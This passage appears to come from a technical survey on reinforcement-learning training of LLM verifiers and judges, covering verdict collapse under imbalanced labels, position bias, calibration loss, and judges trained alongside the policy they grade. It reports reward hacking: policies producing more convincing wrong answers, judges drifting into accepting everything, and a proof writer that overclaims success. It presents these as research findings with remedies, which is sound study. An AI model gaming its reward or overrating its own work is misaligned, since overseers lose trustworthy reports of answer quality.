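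About 75% of the samples in one run were negative, and the verifier quickly shifted towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem. On balanced data, the 7-billion-parameter verifier's reward and F1 score rose gradually together. The researchers had removed the division by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the collapse.

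Their system critiques each solution 16 times and sets the weight of its vote to the share of "True" verdicts plus 0.15. If the verifier always answers "False", all solutions have the same weight and the procedure becomes a plain majority vote. The system also declines to answer when the average share of "True" verdicts is below 0.20, so it would decline every question.

When most labels are positive, judges drift the other way, towards calling every answer correct. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to assess individual steps in mathematical solutions. They labelled a step "correct" if at least one sampled continuation from it reached the right answer, which made 70.2% of the labels positive for one model. In early experiments, the judge scored well by predicting "correct" in most cases. The researchers then discarded enough positive examples to equalise the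 classes, which they describe as essential for stable training. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) balances its data for the same reason.

Bottman and Oblomkov used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter coding model on buggy programs alone. The model could call a program "correct", or call it "buggy" and supply an input on which it fails. In a single run, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% before training to zero after 30 steps.

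Training on moderately imbalanced labels does not always lead to a constant verdict. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers on 20,904 mathematical proofs, about two-thirds of them correct. The 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on their test set rose from 71.6% to 76.8%. Their figures for different kinds of error imply that it rejected 57% of wrong proofs after training, up from 44%, and still accepted about 90% of correct ones. Its initial accuracy was higher than the share of correct proofs in the training data. If it was about as accurate on the training proofs as on the test set, answering "correct" every time would have lowered its reward.

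These researchers found a different bias towards acceptance. Early in training, their verifiers accepted proofs too readily, and acceptances were much shorter than rejections, which have to identify a flaw. Standard GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so a token in a 200-token acceptance counts five times as much as one in a 1,000-token rejection. With this weighting, the verifiers' reasoning shrank to almost nothing while the reward still looked good. Giving every token in the group equal weight led to very long, repetitive responses instead, so they combined the two weightings.

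A verifier can become one-sided even with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The reward can favour one verdict, as in SEVA, and a verifier that shares its weights with the policy can drift towards accepting every answer, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports.

### When correct answers resemble each other

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse in a model trained without true labels, using a combination of two existing methods. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) samples many solutions to a problem and treats the most common answer as correct. In PAG, a single model solves the problem, verifies its solution and revises it if the verdict is negative.

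With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier came to reject nearly every answer, whether correct or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy also collapsed.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to the features of wrong solutions, which tend to vary more in their reasoning than solutions that reach the majority answer. Under the h(1 − h) rule, this could happen because verdicts on similar solutions settle early and stop affecting the shared bias, while verdicts on the varied wrong ones keep shifting it towards rejection. But once the verifier began to reject correct solutions, its verdicts on them would be mixed again and would shift the bias back towards acceptance. Variety alone therefore seems too weak to explain a complete collapse, unless wrong solutions also outnumber correct ones.

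For each problem, the paper's own method, CoVerRL, has the model verify up to eight solutions that give the majority answer and generate an equal number of verifications of one solution that gives the rarest answer. The paper shows mathematically that GRPO then pushes harder on the class of answers, correct or wrong, on which the verifier's verdicts are more mixed. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the push towards rejection is 2.2 times as strong as the push towards acceptance. With three correct answers for every wrong one, the push towards acceptance would be stronger, even though the verifier already accepts too many answers.

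CoVerRL did not collapse, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of balancing. The collapsed baseline used PPO and CoVerRL uses GRPO, and the methods differ in other ways as well. Pan and colleagues removed several parts of CoVerRL one at a time and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after revision, averaged here over four benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7% |
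| Random wrong answer instead of the rarest | 38.4% |
| One majority solution verified instead of up to eight | 37.8% |
| No filtering of problems by the verifier | 36.8% |
| Standard clipping limit | 34.7% |
| Verifier not trained | 33.5% |

None of these versions makes the classes unequal without changing anything else. The Mirror-Verifier experiment is better evidence for balancing, because changing the sampling was enough to stop the collapse.

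### Always choosing the first answer

A pairwise judge can fail in the same way by always preferring the answer in the same position. If the better answer comes first in 75% of the training pairs, a judge that always answers "A" gets an average reward of 0.75. Showing each pair in both orders lowers this to 0.5. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues went further with a consistency reward, which the judge receives only if it is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in only one order, so it gets no reward.

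The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter judge's verdicts on PPE Correctness flipped with the order of the answers, and how accurate they were.

| Judge | Flips | Right in both orders | Average accuracy over the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| Trained on one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 58.0% |
| Trained on both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% |
| Both orders and consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% |

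Training on both orders produced no fewer flips on this benchmark than training on one random order, so the drop to 28.7% came from the consistency reward. The judge became more consistent without becoming better at choosing. It now gets some pairs wrong in both orders that it used to get right in one.

On JudgeBench, training on both orders cut flips from 32.9% to 27.7%, and the consistency reward lowered them only slightly more, to 26.0%. The reward also cannot correct a judge that already always picks the same position, because all its samples earn zero and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

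### Figures that reveal the failure

With a 0/1 reward, the training curve shows accuracy, which can rise while the verifier gets worse. In the first table of this section, accuracy rises from 70% to 77% while the share of correct answers accepted falls from 70% to 32%. The true positive and true negative rates, also called the recall of each class, show the change immediately.

Balanced accuracy combines the two and is 50% for any constant verdict. It also determines how much reward separates correct answers from wrong ones when the policy earns 1 for each accepted answer:

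average reward for correct answers − average reward for wrong answers = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

For the verifier in that table, the difference falls from 0.40 at the start to 0.24 when its accuracy is highest, so by that measure it is a worse reward at its most accurate than it was at the start.

Recall for only one class can be as misleading as accuracy. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained their coding model on buggy programs alone, it identified 92% of buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 26% in a run that also included correct programs. The model's tendency to call correct programs buggy was visible only in its results on correct programs.

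The share of each verdict during training is the easiest warning sign to track, because it requires no labels. In the worked example, "wrong" makes up 60% of verdicts at first and 86% at peak accuracy, while 75% of the answers are wrong throughout. But a matching share proves little, because a verifier that outputs "wrong" at random 75% of the time also matches the labels' proportions, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

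When a source reports only accuracy, it helps to compare that figure with the accuracy of always answering "correct" or always answering "incorrect", whichever is higher. Pan and colleagues report how accurately Qwen2.5-7B, trained with CoVerRL, verified solutions on four benchmarks. The last column assumes that the solutions were the model's own first attempts.

| Benchmark | First attempts correct | Verifier accuracy | Best constant verdict |
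|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 76.8% |
| AMC | 47.6% | 70.9% | 52.4% |
| AIME24 | 14.6% | 58.8% | 85.4% |
| GPQA | 36.2% | 58.4% | 63.8% |

On AIME24, rejecting every solution would have been far more accurate than using the trained verifier, but useless for picking out the few correct solutions. The trained verifier's 58.8% accuracy may still reflect a real ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but only the recall for each class could show this.

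Even balanced accuracy can fail to detect a verifier that gives every answer to a question the same verdict. Suppose a policy gets 90% of its answers right on half the questions and 10% on the other half. A verifier that recognises the easy questions, accepts every answer to them and rejects every answer to the hard ones has a balanced accuracy of 90%, but it doesn't tell the policy which of its answers to a question are better. The share of groups in which every answer gets the same verdict reveals this shortcut, and balancing correct and incorrect answers within each question, as CoVerRL does, removes it.

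### What balancing costs

A verifier that trained on equal numbers will usually meet a different mix in use. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones:

| Policy's answers that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

This matters less when training a policy with GRPO, because correct answers still get 0.6 more reward on average than wrong ones in every row. It matters a lot when developers use the verdicts to filter data or decide whether to show an answer to a user. They can correct for the mix by multiplying the odds of "correct" by the ratio of correct to wrong answers in use, but only if the verifier gives calibrated probabilities instead of bare verdicts. For example, a probability of 80% becomes 31% when one answer in ten is correct.

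No single training mix would fit every use. The share of correct answers varies by benchmark: the 7-billion-parameter solver in *Critique to Verify* got 23% of its answers right on AIME24 and 84% on MATH-500. The kinds of error can also differ between training and use. CoVerRL takes its wrong examples from the rarest answers, but its filter has to catch wrong answers that won the majority vote. Even with equal class sizes, its Qwen3-1.7B verifier still accepted about half of the wrong answers at the end of training. The share it caught had risen from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of correct answers.

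Discarding examples to balance the labels also wastes data. With 750 wrong answers and 250 correct ones, it removes half of them. Tripling the reward for the right verdict on a correct answer would keep all the data, but standard GRPO cancels the difference when it divides by the standard deviation, because all judgments in a group share the same label. Unequal rewards do work without that division, but they can overcorrect. When Bottman and Oblomkov made the average reward for "buggy" three times that for "correct" on buggy programs, their two coding models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. At a ratio of two, the figures were 79% and 78%.

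## Judges trained together with the model they grade

Most of the judges described so far finished training before a policy learned from their scores. Some developers instead keep training the judge alongside the policy, or use one model as both. The measured reward can then rise because the judge has become more lenient, even if the answers are no better.

Suppose a share a of the policy's answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones (its false positive rate). If each accepted answer earns 1, then

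average reward = a·t + (1 − a)·f

With a = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the average is 0.58. Raising accuracy by ten points lifts it to 0.62, but raising the false positive rate, f, by ten points lifts it to 0.66. Most answers are wrong in this example, so getting more of them accepted raises the average more than correcting them does. The false positive rate can rise because the judge becomes more lenient or because the wrong answers become more convincing.

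### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Updates that can raise the reward without better answers |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge | Policy updates that make wrong answers more convincing |
| Judge retrained in turns with the policy | The same policy updates between retrainings, and any retraining on labels that are too generous |
| Judge and policy updated together, with separate weights | The same policy updates, and judge updates if the judge reward favours leniency |
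| One model in both roles | Potentially any update, because a change to the answers can also change the verdicts |

*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to check the work of agents that operate graphical interfaces, then freezes it while GRPO trains the agent. Jiang and colleagues alternate between training the judge and training the model that writes its criteria. They finish training both models before a policy learns from them, so their judge is also frozen while the policy trains.

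Sharing weights changes the mathematics of the update. *REAL* (2026) notes that the usual policy-gradient formula assumes a reward that does not depend on the policy's parameters. If the same parameters produce both the answer and its reward R, the slope of the average reward has two parts:

∇J = E[R·∇log π(answer)] + E[∇R]

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the model already gives, whether or not higher scores are warranted. GRPO computes only the first part when it trains on the answers alone, so the verdicts change only as a side effect. Developers add the second part if they also reward the model for favourable verdicts.

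A saved copy of the original judge can show what has changed. Let P(answers, judge) be the acceptance rate for a given set of answers and a given version of the judge. Then

P(new, new) − P(old, old) = [P(new, old) − P(old, old)] + [P(new, new) − P(new, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new answers and the second is the effect of the new judge. A separate correctness check is still necessary, because the first bracket does not distinguish better answers from more convincing errors.

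### Always-yes collapse

*Soft-SVeRL* tests this arrangement with one model, the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B, which both writes the answers and grades them. The researchers trained it on 56,339 prompts with explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. The share of these criteria that Command R7B judged its answer to meet determined the reward. The researchers measured real progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

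Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the judge starts answering "yes" for almost every criterion. They give two causes. The judge and the policy share biases, so the judge is likely to be overconfident about the answers the policy produces most easily. The shared update can also raise the reward by making the judge more permissive, which is the second part of the slope above.

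A control run that used a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge helps to separate these causes. After 200 steps, the policy's IFEval score was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start. The frozen judge had the same biases that the trained judge started with, so the judge's changing weights look like the main cause of the fall, although the control ran for only half as long. The control also shows that freezing a weak judge can prevent collapse without improving the policy.

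GRPO stops updating the policy once the judge accepts everything. Most of the damage to the answers must therefore have happened before the judge fully collapsed, unless updates to the verdicts also harmed the answers.

The stabilized version of *Soft-SVeRL* has the model vote several times on each criterion and adds two terms to the objective. One trains the model's verdicts on examples with known labels and on "replayed" examples, which are the policy's own recent answers, labelled by the model's votes. The other penalizes "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one criterion. With eight votes and the thresholds from the experiments, one such answer might produce the following:

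| "Yes" votes | Criterion counts as met | Label for replay | Penalty on "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 of 8 | No | None | Yes |
| 2 of 8 | No | No | Yes |
| 0 of 8 | No | No | No |

In the first row, replay pushes the judge towards "yes" while the penalty pushes it towards "no", even if the answer really meets that criterion. This conflict may explain why a heavy penalty worked less well than a light one. The researchers trained each stabilized version for 100 steps:

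| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

If these figures are shares of the 541 prompts, each has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent collapse or delay it. The policy did much better with a separate judge, the frozen GPT-OSS-20B, reaching 82.41% after 200 steps with the same source of checklists.

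### When the answers change and the judge does not

The reward can inflate in self-play even if the judge's weights contribute almost nothing to the inflation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge their own answers without seeing the solutions. For each question, Zhou paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected, then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to make the accepted one more likely. The models had to answer in a short format with their reasoning mode switched off, which kept accuracy low. A hidden check compared the final answers with the true ones.

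After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. At the start, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers. Because most answers were wrong, these errors made up about 72% of everything it accepted, so DPO was mostly training the model to imitate them.

In a separate comparison, Zhou changed only the reward. Training on the model's own verdicts raised acceptance by 0.14 but left accuracy flat. Training on exact matches with the true answers raised accuracy by 0.03, with no statistically significant change in acceptance. The inflation therefore came from the reward, not from DPO itself.

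To find out whether the judge had changed, Zhou graded the wrong answers from before and after training with a frozen copy of the original judge. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% at 8 billion, and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers:

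| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

The frozen copy's rise is almost as large as the model's own, so the new answers explain nearly all of the inflation. In always-yes collapse, by contrast, the judge itself becomes more permissive. Llama's false positive rate rose only about a third as much as Qwen3-4B's, however, which suggests that part of the effect was specific to the Qwen family.

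Zhou also proposes a risk score that developers can calculate before training:

risk = false positive rate × (1 − accuracy)

This is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. According to the study, it ranks the severity of the inflation across answer formats and model families. When the models could reason at length, for example, accuracy was 76–88% and the final gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.13. The ranking is less reliable across sizes of the same model, as the study's own figures show:

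| Qwen3 model | False positive rate before | Accuracy before | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.3% | 18.0% | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 4B | 65.2% | 30.5% | 0.45 | 0.609 |
| 8B | 44.1% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.620 |
| 14B | 60.8% | 42.2% | 0.35 | 0.531 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. The score counts the errors the judge already accepts, and a stricter judge leaves more room for that number to grow. Accuracy alone sets a firmer limit on the gap, which cannot exceed the share of wrong answers because acceptance cannot exceed 100%.

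The outcome also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five random seeds, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run in which acceptance does not rise is therefore weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

### Retraining the judge in turns

Retraining can bring a judge up to date with the policy's new answers. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) shows why this might be necessary, using models that both create images and score how well the images match a prompt. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between a frozen judge's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. In matched runs, the judge's scores rose while the panel's fell, whether the judge was frozen or shared the generator's changing weights.

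The researchers then retrained the judge on the current generator's images, using the model's own labels. Over five rounds, agreement with the panel recovered after each retraining, but to a lower peak each time. New examples alone did not stop this decline when the labels came from the system being trained.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a model that writes mathematical proofs and retraining the verifier that grades them. The verifier was first trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1, and it received more reward the closer its score was to theirs. This reward did not check the verifier's stated reasons, so the verifier could report flaws that did not exist and still receive full reward. The mathematicians therefore also graded its written analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a "meta-verifier"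 that checks whether the reported flaws are real. After the researchers added the meta-verifier's feedback to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed equally accurate.

In each round, the verifier trained first. The proof writer then started from a copy of the verifier's weights and trained against the verifier's scores. When researchers simply asked a proof writer to assess its own work, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for accurate self-assessment too:

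reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The model judges its own work, but overrating it cannot raise the reward. The verifier assigns both the proof score and the quality grade. A writer that gives a worthless proof full marks gets no reward, while one that reports the failure can get up to 0.24. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the maximum reward is 0.50 if the writer claims a perfect score and 0.62 if it reports 0.5.

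In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and repeated meta-verification checked whether the reported flaws were real. If no analysis found a valid flaw, the proof scored 1. Repeating the analysis works well against random oversights, but it cannot catch a flaw that the verifier never recognises. If each analysis has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, 16 independent analyses all miss it only 3% of the time.

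Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. Experts also graded the final system's best proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition and gave them 118 out of 120 points. The verifier evidently remained useful after human labelling stopped, but both it and the meta-verifier were first trained on human labels.

### Updating both models together

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier with separate weights, updating the verifier once for every three solver updates. The solver earns a reward for a correct final answer and another for each step the verifier marks correct. The verifier earns a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key, so it gains nothing by accepting a wrong solution. But because most early solutions were wrong, the verifier soon called every solution incorrect. This stopped when the researchers gave more weight to its verdicts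 on correct solutions.

The answer key also leaves the verdicts on individual steps unsupervised. A verifier could mark every step of a wrong solution as correct, reject the final answer and still get full credit for its verdict. The researchers limited the possible damage by lowering the weight of the step rewards from 0.1 to 0.001 during training.

The step verdicts became useful. Under GRPO, the solver averaged 46.1% across five mathematics benchmarks with the verifier and 37.0% without it. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in solutions, the trained verifier scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for a prompted model of the same size and family.

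A smaller experiment compared training the solver and verifier together with freezing one of them. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and a program can check every step. Training both models gave the best solver and a steadily improving verifier. The verifier soon stopped improving when the solver was frozen. When the verifier was frozen instead, the solver made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished worse than a solver trained without any verifier. Freezing an inaccurate judge can therefore be worse than training it, provided the training has a reliable source of labels.

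*ARCO* (2026) similarly uses the observed outcome of a task. Its evaluator writes criteria, scores each step of an agent's work, and learns from the same attempts as the agent. Training pushes the step scores to add up to the outcome, so raising them all would eventually increase the evaluator's loss. But the total does not show which steps deserve credit, and the evaluator could reduce its loss by writing meaningless criteria. A second loss term keeps the wording close to that of the evaluator's initial training.

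### Two models that supervise each other

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained two models together without labels. Each model answers a question 12 times and is rewarded for answers that match the other model's most common answer. Neither model reads or scores the other's work. The two can still raise their rewards without improving if they settle on the same wrong answer.

The paper analyses a simplified case with one question and two possible answers. A model that learns from its own majority vote ends up always right if its initial chance of answering correctly is above 0.5, and always wrong if it is below 0.5. Two models that learn from each other both end up right if their initial chances add up to more than 1, and both wrong if they add up to less than 1.

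| Initial chances | Each learns from its own vote | Each learns from the other's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |

Mutual supervision can therefore improve a weak model or make a strong one worse. If the initial chances were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, both methods would end with half of the answers correct. Mutual supervision does better only if more pairs add up to above 1 than below 1, which tends to happen when the models are fairly accurate and make different mistakes.

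The experiments met these conditions well enough for training to help. The version below pairs models from different families and gives one of them rephrased questions. "Own vote" refers to TTRL. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Own vote | Other model's vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
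| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Training on a model's own vote eventually collapsed for the two larger models, and their final accuracy on one mathematics benchmark was about 22 points lower than with mutual supervision. Across 12 runs of mutual supervision, gains over TTRL tended to be larger when the two paired models' majority answers agreed less often. At the end of training, those answers agreed on about 80% of questions when both models came from the same family, 68% when they came from different families, and 60% when the questions were also rephrased.

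### Whether an outside anchor is necessary

The jointly trained verifiers in *RL Tango* and *DeepSeekMath-V2* depended on outside labels, and every stabilized version of *Soft-SVeRL* in the table above used labelled examples. Such labels do not seem essential, however, since *Co-RL* improved four models without them, and CoVerRL kept a single model that played both roles from collapsing, using only majority votes as labels. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a model with an evaluator's probability of answering "yes" to questions such as "Is the answer correct?". They report accuracy comparable to training with labels.

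The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that when many answers are wrong, the reward needs some information beyond the judge's assessment of the answer it is grading. Votes provide such information, but they can be wrong, and *JURY-RL* (2026) warns of training that reinforces a popular wrong answer. Its subtitle, "Votes Propose, Proofs Dispose", suggests formal proofs as another source, since a proof can establish whether an answer is right without a label.

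Adding more judges of the same kind did not help in Zhou's self-play experiments. When an answer earned a reward only if judges from three model families all accepted it, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which played no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

The inflation stopped when the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepted that answer only if the two matched. When this method supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

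This reward used no labels, but it relied on a judge far more capable than the policy. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, restricted to short answers, solved about 21%. In a coding test, judges chose among 16 programs. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between acceptance and correctness fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

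## Loss of calibration and rewards that restore it

A model can become more accurate in training while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which of its answers are right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, after GRPO training on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On problems from the AIME24 competition, the model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, or from about 0.08 to 0.03 in standard deviation. The trained model had almost the same high confidence in all its answers but solved only 42.5% of the problems.

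The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. In the last two rows, the model stated its confidence in words instead.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

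The calibration error fell because accuracy rose by 11 points, bringing it closer to the model's high confidence. AUROC also fell, which means the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its stated confidence ended up separating them little better than guessing. Ma and colleagues also report a measure that counts only overconfidence, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. The evidence for a loss of discrimination is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general rise in overconfidence.

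### Why accuracy can rise while the ranking gets worse

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's confidence in a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. It uses AUROC to test whether correct responses get higher confidence than wrong ones to the same question. During GRPO training, AUROC fell steadily while accuracy rose. Wang, Lou and colleagues had already removed the division by the standard deviation, so that step cannot be the only cause of lost calibration.

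The proof starts from GRPO's advantages. Subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward has the same effect as comparing every correct response with every wrong one and widening the log-probability gap between them. Each additional unit of gap counts equally, even if the pair is already in the right order, whereas AUROC depends only on whether each gap is positive. An invented example with three pairs shows how GRPO's objective and AUROC can disagree. The last column uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), for which lower is better.

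| Gaps in the three pairs | Pairs in the right order | Sum of the gaps | Sum of the logistic losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| 4, −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.97 |

GRPO's implicit objective favors the second row because one very wide gap outweighs an additional reversed pair, whereas the logistic loss favors the first. The theorem proves only that GRPO does not guarantee a better ranking, but experiments show that the ranking actually gets worse.

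The remedy, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), replaces the linear objective with the logistic one, which gives the most weight to pairs in the wrong order. At the setting used for the 7-billion-parameter model, a pair with a gap of −0.5 counts about six times as much as one with a gap of 1. CAPO also filters out correct responses to which the original model assigns very low probability, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability, which may contain only a small error. On the AIME 2025 problems, AUROC was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.78 and 0.63 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Accuracy was similar to that with GRPO or higher. Applying the filter to GRPO without the new objective did not improve AUROC.

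### Measurements on judges

Both studies concern models that rate their own answers. When such a model becomes more likely to write a response, its confidence in that response rises automatically. A judge's score for another model's answer has no such link to the probability of the answer, so the theorem does not directly apply to judges.

Reinforcement learning improved the calibration of two judges. Garg and colleagues' verifier, described earlier, gave ratings that matched the share of correct solutions more closely after training. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* compares two answers, mostly in Indian languages, and says which is better and by how much. A term in its reward brought the distribution of its verdicts closer to that of the labels. The share of verdicts that would have to change for the two distributions to match fell from 0.327 to 0.083, with no loss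 of accuracy. Later checkpoints were worse on both measures, so the developers kept the one from step 100.

Matching the overall distribution is a weak test, because a judge could give the right number of strong preferences but attach them to the wrong pairs. Both judges also trained on rewards that depend on the size of the score, so their results do not show how the basic 0/1 reward affects calibration. The prediction that this reward drives verdict probabilities towards 0 and 1 still rests on the formula and on related results, such as those from Bereket and Leskovec's forecasters.

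### Splitting the Brier score

To see what training has damaged, it helps to split the Brier score into parts. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to choose between given options, uses this split in a general form. For a judge that scores answers as correct or incorrect, it reads:

Brier = Σ w(s)·(s − o(s))² − Σ w(s)·(o(s) − ō)² + ō·(1 − ō)

Here w(s) is the share of answers that get score s, o(s) is the share of those answers that are correct, and ō is the share of all answers that are correct. The first sum is the calibration error in squared form. The second measures discrimination, since it grows as the share of correct answers varies more from score to score. The last term depends only on the answers.

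Suppose a set of answers consists of four equally large groups, in which 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the answers are correct. Half of all answers are then correct and the last term is 0.25. Three invented judges score the groups as follows:

| Judge | Scores for the four groups | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
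| Polarized | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Rescaling replaces each score with the fraction of answers given that score that are correct, which removes the calibration error and leaves discrimination unchanged. The generous judge has a worse Brier score than the polarized judge before rescaling but a better one afterward, because its scores still separate all four groups. The polarized judge gives the groups at 90% and 70% the same score, so no function of that score can separate them. The constant judge improves the most, but its rescaled score is 0.5 for every answer.

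The polarized judge loses little discrimination in this example because it still separates good answers from bad ones. The loss matters more when all the answers to a prompt are similar in quality. If a policy's eight answers all come from the two best groups, the polarized judge gives them all the same score.

### Rescaling after training

In practice, developers usually fit a smooth curve instead of a separate value for each score. Platt scaling, the most common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, adjusts the log-odds of the score with two numbers:

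new score = σ(a·log-odds + b)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With a = 0.96 and b = −2.2, the generous judge's scores become 0.90, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.10, which is almost perfect. Temperature scaling uses only the factor a. It can make scores more or less extreme, but it always leaves 0.5 where it is, so it could not correct the generous judge's score of 0.50 for answers that are 10% correct. Neither method changes the order of the scores or breaks ties, provided that a is positive.

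Fitting a temperature can also go wrong. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model that chooses between written options, such as the departments that might handle a letter. They note that if the model gets every calibration example right, the best-fitting temperature makes its probabilities as extreme as possible. They therefore limit the temperature and report when the data did not determine it. When they have only a few labelled examples from the real task, they pull the temperature towards the one fitted on a larger synthetic set, and they pull it more strongly when the small set leaves more uncertainty.

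If the scores themselves have lost the distinctions, a new classifier that rereads the answer may recover them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate 7-billion-parameter models to estimate whether another model's answers were correct. These classifiers are judges in the sense used here, although they were trained on labelled examples and not by reinforcement learning. On questions like those in training, the better calibrated of two classifiers had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for the answering model's own stated confidence. On six other datasets, the classifier's calibration error rose to 0.24 and its AUROC fell to 0.58. It was still better than the model's own confidence, but testing it only on familiar questions would have overstated its reliability.

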